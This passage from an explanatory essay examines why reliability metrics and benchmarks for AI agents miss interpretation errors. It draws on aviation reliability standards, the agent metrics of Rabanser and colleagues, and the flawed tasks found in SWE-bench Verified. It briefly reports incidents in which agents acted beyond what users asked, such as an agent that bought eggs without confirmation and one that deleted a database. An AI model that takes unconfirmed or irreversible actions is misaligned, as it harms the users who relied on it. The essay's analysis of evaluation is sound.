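A newspaper columnist publicised the egg purchase, and a company founder who was already posting about the experiment on social media publicised the deleted database. OpenAI chooses which of its own cases to publish. It released six in September 2026 with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and it describes the framework as voluntary. Like pilots' voluntary reports, these cases show that a failure can happen, and sometimes how, but not how often or which kind of failure is most common.

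Incident reports also over-represent failures that are sudden and easy to see. Anthropic sampled almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built and found that only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most misreadings therefore probably involve actions that somebody could undo. A person who gets an unwanted delivery of eggs notices when it arrives. But if an agent archives the wrong 700 customer files, the manager may not find out until somebody needs one, and may then assume that a colleague moved it.

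## How reliability metrics miss interpretation errors

Before deployment, reliability tests might catch misreadings that usage logs and incident reports would miss. They can do this only if testers count a misread request as a failure. Testing methods come largely from engineering, where automation usually has a fixed specification.

### Failure rates in aviation

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function for a stated period under stated conditions. An altitude hold that drifts from the selected altitude has failed, so engineers can count such failures and divide by the hours flown.

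The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises aircraft manufacturers, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such condition should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours on average. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years will fly 90 million hours. At the permitted rate, engineers would expect 0.09 occurrences of a given catastrophic condition in the fleet's life.

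The FAA distinguishes failures from errors. In a failure, a component stops working as intended. An error is a wrong action by the crew or maintenance staff, or a mistake in the requirements, design or implementation. Errors can cause failures and contribute to accidents, but the FAA doesn't count them as failures. During development, manufacturers systematically check the requirements for mistakes. If the likely explanations of the Strasbourg crash are right, the autopilot did what its specification required until the impact, so a count of autopilot failures would leave out the crash.

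Safety engineers have long objected to treating reliability as a measure of safety. Leveson (2020) argues in *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?* that a chemical plant can produce chemicals very reliably while polluting everything around it. Reusing software that had worked safely in the Ariane 4 rocket led to the loss of an Ariane 5. Testing can show that software meets its requirements, but not that the requirements are right. Leveson, who has examined hundreds of accident reports over 40 years, says virtually all accidents involving software came from unsafe requirements. This is one expert's judgement, not a published count, but testing would have the same limit even if the share were much smaller.

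Leveson's reasoning about safety also applies to agents, although many misread requests are harmless. Engineers write an autopilot's requirements years before a flight, and other engineers review them. An agent given a loosely worded request has to write some of the requirements itself, and often starts work before anyone has reviewed them.

### Twelve metrics for agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to apply engineering ideas of reliability to agents. Rabanser and colleagues explain that the classical definition doesn't transfer directly, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure for an agent or which tasks and conditions it should handle. They instead measure four things that safety-critical industries care about: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

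The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the requests, changed data formats, and injected faults such as timeouts into a fifth of the tool calls. Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

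The last column of this table assumes that an agent misreads a task the same way on every run and that the grader knows the intended reading.

| Metric | Calculation | Effect of the misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task | None: the task scores 1 |
| Consistency of action types | 1 minus the average difference between runs in the mix of actions | None |
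| Consistency of action order | 1 minus the average difference between runs in the sequence of actions | None |
| Resource consistency | Falls as cost and time vary more between successful runs | None: the runs all fail |
| Fault robustness | Accuracy with injected faults divided by normal accuracy, at most 1 | Little: both accuracies fall |
| Environment robustness | The same ratio with changed data formats | Little: both accuracies fall |
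| Prompt robustness | The same ratio with reworded requests | Little, if the new wording is equally ambiguous |
| Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate | Lower if the agent was confident |
| Discrimination | Share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence | Lower if the agent was confident |
| Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 or 0) | Lower if the agent was confident |
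| Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no listed rule | Lower only if the misreading breaks a rule |
| Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity in tasks with a broken rule | Depends on how bad the broken rule is |

Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability by averaging the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. They report accuracy and safety separately.

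The formula for outcome consistency comes from the variance of a result that can only be success or failure. This variance is p(1 − p), and its highest value is 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting from 1 gives

1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in four of five runs has a success rate of p = 0.8 and scores 0.36. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Suppose the office manager uses "old" to mean former customers, but on all five runs the agent takes it to mean unchanged for three years. Then p is 0 and the agent gets a perfect score of 1. If a new version interprets the word correctly in half of its runs, the manager is better off, but the score falls from 1 to 0.

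Rabanser and colleagues chose this formula so that consistency would measure something different from accuracy. An agent that fails the same tasks every time is easier to manage than one that fails at random, because people can learn which tasks not to give it. But they can learn this only if they find out about the failures, and a manager who never discovers the misreading will keep giving the agent the same kind of task.

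### When repeated runs reveal a misreading

Outcome consistency can detect when an agent's interpretation changes between runs. An agent that picks one of two readings at random has p = 0.5 and scores 0. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) studied six models and 19 tasks and found that the quality of the task description affected consistency more than the choice of model did. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that clearer instructions improved both the performance and the reliability of agents that operate a computer, although the agents remained somewhat inconsistent on well-specified tasks. Inconsistent results may therefore indicate an unclear request, but they can have other causes.

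Consistent results offer limited reassurance, because many errors recur across runs. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 61 per cent of its errors on questions where it followed at most two different action sequences across the ten runs, compared with 25 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 points. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed worked better for three of the models, raising their accuracy to 87 or 88 per cent but leaving 38 to 46 per cent of the questions unanswered.

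Mehta's figures show that repeating a question fails to reveal a large share of one good model's mistakes. But these questions had definite answers, so the figures don't show how often agents misread vague requests in the same way each time. A misreading could be especially stable if it comes from the most common sense of a word, since the model will probably choose that sense on most runs.

### What the other metrics can detect

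To measure prompt robustness, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five new versions of each request and told it to preserve all the information. A good paraphrase of the manager's request, such as "pls tidy up the old customer files", is just as ambiguous as the original. An agent that takes "old" to refer to the age of the files will do so for both versions and show no loss of robustness. The metric therefore doesn't measure whether the agent chose the meaning the manager intended.

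Rewording a task can reveal a misreading that depends on the wording, and several models did noticeably worse on reworded GAIA questions. But paraphrases can also change the meaning by accident. In one published example, a traveller's "3 checked bags" become "a few bags with me", three in total. These could include hand luggage, so an agent might reasonably book something different. This example comes from a stronger form of rewording than the one used for the main results. If other paraphrases also lose details, some of the measured fall in accuracy is due to missing information.

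Accuracy includes interpretation errors when runs are graded against what the user wanted. In its airline tasks, τ-bench compares the final state of the database with a target state, so an agent that misunderstands the customer and changes the wrong flight fails. The agent can also message the simulated customer for more information. Accuracy counts both wrong goals and wrong execution as failures, but the figure alone doesn't show which one caused a run to fail.

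Calibration is a more specific check. After each τ-bench task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, considering, among other things, how clear and unambiguous the task was. An agent that recognised the two senses of "old" could say 60 instead of 95. One that overlooked them would probably say 95, which would worsen its calibration if the grader marked the result wrong. In either case, the agent gives its rating after it has moved the files, so the rating can't prevent a mistake.

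A misreading that leads to a forbidden action would show up in the compliance score. One rule in τ-bench prohibits an agent from cancelling, deleting or changing anything unless the customer requested or confirmed it, and GPT-4o judges whether the agent broke the rule. If the manager had said "archive" and the agent deleted the files, the violation would be obvious. With "clean up", GPT-4o would have to decide whether the manager had requested deletion, which is the same ambiguity the agent faced.

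Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have given early warning of Operator's unwanted egg purchase. Compliance tests could have found purchases made without the user's confirmation. They also suggest that differences between runs would have exposed the behaviour, but this works only if Operator asked for confirmation in some runs and not in others. If it bought the eggs without asking every time, its behaviour would be consistent.

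Rabanser and colleagues don't present their reliability scores as proof that an agent does what people want. They leave alignment with human values out of their scope and warn that a consistent, robust and calibrated agent can still pursue goals the user did not intend. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan add that researchers have done far too little to measure how well agents work with people. A company could mistake a high reliability score for an estimate of how often its staff will get what they asked for.

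### A hundred requests

An example shows how far those two figures can differ. Suppose an office gives an agent 100 requests. Eighty are clear, and the other 20 can each be read in two ways. For these, 70 per cent of users want the more common reading. The agent always takes that reading and carries it out perfectly.

If the builders of a benchmark drop the 20 unclear requests, the agent scores 80 out of 80. If they keep them and label the common reading as correct, it scores 100 out of 100. In the office, 94 people get what they wanted: all 80 who made clear requests and 14 of the other 20. With 60 unclear requests instead of 20, the benchmark score is still 100 per cent, but the agent satisfies only 82 people, the 40 who made clear requests and 42 of the other 60.

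The choice of labels also affects calibration. Compare an agent that always reports 100 per cent confidence with a more careful one that works identically but reports 70 per cent on the unclear requests. With 20 unclear requests, the scores are:

| | Graded by the common reading | Graded by each user's intention |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, either agent | 100% | 94% |
| Outcome consistency, either agent | 1 | 1 |
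| Calibration, always 100% confident | 1 | 0.94 |
| Calibration, 70% confident on unclear requests | 0.94 | 1 |

The careful agent's confidence is exactly right for these users, yet the agent gets the lower calibration score on the benchmark. Training agents to do well on this benchmark would teach them to ignore real ambiguity.

The benchmark can also rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose another agent asks about every unclear request and learns what the user meant, but makes an execution error in 3 per cent of all tasks. It satisfies 97 users, three more than the agent that never asks. On the clear tasks, however, it scores 97 per cent and the other agent scores 100, so a buyer comparing the scores would choose the agent that satisfies fewer users.

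The 20 and 70 per cent figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. If only 2 per cent of requests were unclear, the agent that never asks would satisfy 99.4 per cent of users, and the benchmark would be nearly right. The gap also shrinks if users mostly agree about what an unclear request means.

### How SWE-bench Verified removed unclear tasks

Researchers commonly drop unclear tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous specifications. Accuracy and calibration improved on the remaining tasks. In *Key Findings*, Princeton's summary of the results, the group takes this as evidence that clean data matters. An agent that solves a task correctly and confidently shouldn't look overconfident because the answer key is wrong. But removing a task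 with two sensible readings also removed a test of whether the agent would notice the ambiguity.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark from which Ambig-SWE took its 500 software problems. The original SWE-bench consists of problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a report and the project's code, and its solution must pass hidden tests taken from the change that originally solved the problem.

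Some of the bug reports were too vague to serve as test questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example in which someone noticed that a program ignored a setting called "copy" and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test required the program to warn users, in a particular wording, that the setting was no longer in use. The developers had chosen that wording in a discussion the agent couldn't see, so an agent could repair the setting competently and still fail.

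OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks. Three reviewers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 for how underspecified the report was and how unfair the tests were. OpenAI discarded a task if any reviewer gave a rating of 2 or more or reported another major problem. Reviewers flagged 38.3 per cent of the tasks for underspecified reports and 61.1 per cent for unfair tests. OpenAI discarded 68.3 per cent of the tasks and chose 500 of the rest for the new benchmark. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16 per cent on the original tasks to 33.2 per cent on the new benchmark.

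Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the review removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. The filter made sense for OpenAI's purpose of measuring how well models could program, but a score on the 500 tasks doesn't measure how an agent handles a vague report. Project maintainers can't discard such reports so easily, and often have to ask the writer what they meant.

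One strict reviewer was enough to flag a task, so the 38.3 per cent is a poor estimate of how many reports are unclear in ordinary work. If each reviewer had flagged 15 per cent of the tasks at random, the three together would have flagged 1 − 0.85³, or 38.6 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter was probably too strict.

### What happened to the benchmark

SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of progress, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4 per cent of them had serious flaws in the tests or the description, despite an earlier review. Because the audit covered tasks that a strong model often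 failed, the share for the whole benchmark must be lower, but these flawed tasks, about 82 in total, alone make up 16 per cent of it.

Many of these flaws arose because the tests required details that the request left out. Reviewers found that 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks had tests that required one way of writing the solution, such as using a function name that the report did not mention. Another 18.8 per cent had tests for features beyond those in the report. In one task, the original developers had fixed three faults at once, and the tests checked all three, but the report described only one. Agents that followed the report exactly failed, as they would have in the cases that LHAW classed as "new tasks" and discarded.

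OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested had seen some of the problems or solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of these tasks had tests that required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. According to the model's written reasoning, the setting had appeared around that version of the software. The model was apparently reproducing the developers' solution from its training data, but the test result would have been the same if it had correctly interpreted an incomplete request.

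OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents helped with the audit and could search the code around each problem. This let the auditors distinguish ambiguity that an agent could resolve by studying the project from missing information that it could not reasonably infer. This filter is better than removing every vague report because it keeps the tasks in which an agent has to look for the answer.

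SWE-bench Pro adds a section of requirements meant to make vague reports fair. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about an audit of 100 tasks, the writer complains that these sections often specify details of the solution that the tests don't check. Adding such details removes the ambiguity while keeping the task in the benchmark, but it also makes the instructions far more precise than most users would write.

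Researchers still use SWE-bench Verified despite its problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, for example, still describes the benchmark but labels it "Flawed". OpenAI did not add deliberately unclear tasks in response to any of the audits, and such tasks would serve a different purpose from the one OpenAI intended.

### Testing clear and unclear versions together

A benchmark could keep its clear tasks and add an unclear version of each, as Ambig-SWE and AM-Bench already do. Reporting the two success rates separately avoids having to decide how many unclear tasks a benchmark should contain. If u is the share of unclear requests in a particular office, the expected success rate there is

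(1 − u) · S(clear) + u · S(unclear)

In the example of the hundred requests, S(clear) is 100 per cent and S(unclear) is 70 per cent. An office where 20 per cent of requests are unclear would expect a score of 94 per cent, and one where 60 per cent are unclear would expect 82 per cent, so a single score can't be accurate for both.

Test builders could also write two versions of one unclear request, each with a different hidden intention. In one, the manager wants to archive files that haven't been changed in three years. In the other, the manager wants to archive files belonging to former customers. An agent that always interprets the request the same way will pass one version and fail the other, however well it carries out the task. To pass both, it has to ask or find evidence of what this manager wants. If most managers meant the same thing, giving the versions equal weight would exaggerate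 the problem, so the builders would also need to find out how often people intend each one.

### Giving credit for useful questions

An agent that asks a useful question should score better than one that guesses. Ask-F1, the score used in HiL-Bench, rewards useful questions but does not account for how much each missing piece of information matters. Another option is to add up the time users lose. In the example, the agent that never asks misreads six requests, so if each mistake wastes 60 minutes, users lose 360 minutes. An agent that asks a 5-minute question about each of the 20 unclear requests takes up 100 minutes, so it should score better. If each mistake wastes 10 minutes, users lose only 60 minutes to guessing, so the agent that never asks should score better.

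A score that counts both mistakes and questions requires its builders to decide how heavily to penalize each, and people will disagree about the penalties. But leaving the penalties out is also a choice, because a benchmark that doesn't count how many questions an agent asks gives no weight to the user's time.

Scoring could also reflect whether somebody can undo the mistake. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, adds recoverability to the four dimensions of Rabanser and colleagues for systems that act on the outside world. Such a measure would penalize archiving the wrong files less than deleting them, even if both actions came from the same misreading.

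### Checking with the person who asked

The most direct test of interpretation is to ask the people who made the requests whether they got what they meant. Judging success from transcripts, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, is much cheaper, but the judge may misread a request in the same way as the agent. AI judges make mistakes even when requests are fairly clear. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) had three AI judges review solutions by 35 agents to 250 problems from SWE-bench Verified, and the judges accepted many solutions that had failed the tests. On the same problem, they were more likely to accept a failed solution if it came from a stronger agent.

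One explanation is that stronger agents make more convincing mistakes. Another is that some of these solutions were correct. SWE-bench Verified has tests that reject correct work, and stronger agents presumably produce more of it. In that case, the judges would have been right about some solutions that the tests wrongly rejected. Asking the person who reported the problem could help settle which explanation is right.

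People can also grade the work. OpenAI points to GDPval, a benchmark in which experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade each result as a whole. This avoids rejecting good work over a detail that no one mentioned. But a reviewer who did not write the request still has to interpret it, and may read it differently from the person who did.

A check with the actual requester would work best if it began before the agent started work. The office manager could look at ten sample files and write down what should happen to each, without showing the agent the answers. Comparing those answers with the result would be more informative than asking "Is this what you wanted?", since people may accept a tidy result without noticing what is missing. The manager might still change their mind or find that they had never decided. It would help to record these cases separately from interpretation errors.

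Such checks need many people. If an agent's true satisfaction rate is 94 per cent, an estimate based on 200 requests would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. To reliably distinguish that agent from one that satisfies 97 per cent of users, researchers would need about 750 requests for each. A company could run checks this large for an agent it already uses widely, but it would struggle to do so for every new model.

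### The case for clear tasks

Benchmark builders have a good reason to remove unclear tasks, because scores are hard to compare without an agreed answer. If one agent archives the old files and another archives those of former customers, a grader who accepts only the first result rewards a lucky guess. A grader who accepts both can't tell whether either agent understood the manager. If different people grade different agents, a gap between the scores may come from differences between the graders.

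Clear tasks also make experiments repeatable. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on every task, then repeated the tasks with faults and new wordings. They couldn't have asked a real customer to judge each result, and a customer who had seen a dozen attempts might no longer want the same thing. Automatic tests score the same result the same way every time. They also let researchers study execution separately from interpretation.

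These are strong arguments for keeping clear tasks, but builders can still include unclear ones. A request can be vague while its intended result is exact. LHAW, for example, keeps the complete request for the grader. The agent then needs a fair way to discover the intention, either from the files or by asking.

Graders can sometimes agree on what an agent should do even when they disagree about what the request means. Suppose half of them think "old" in "clean up the old customer files" describes the files, and half think it describes the customers. They may all agree that the agent shouldn't delete 1,200 files based on either reading, and that it should ask first or do something reversible. A benchmark could score that decision without settling what "old" means. The graders would find it harder to agree if the stakes were lower, such as when the agent only had to sort the files into folders,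 because some would want it to ask first and others would prefer that it just do the work.
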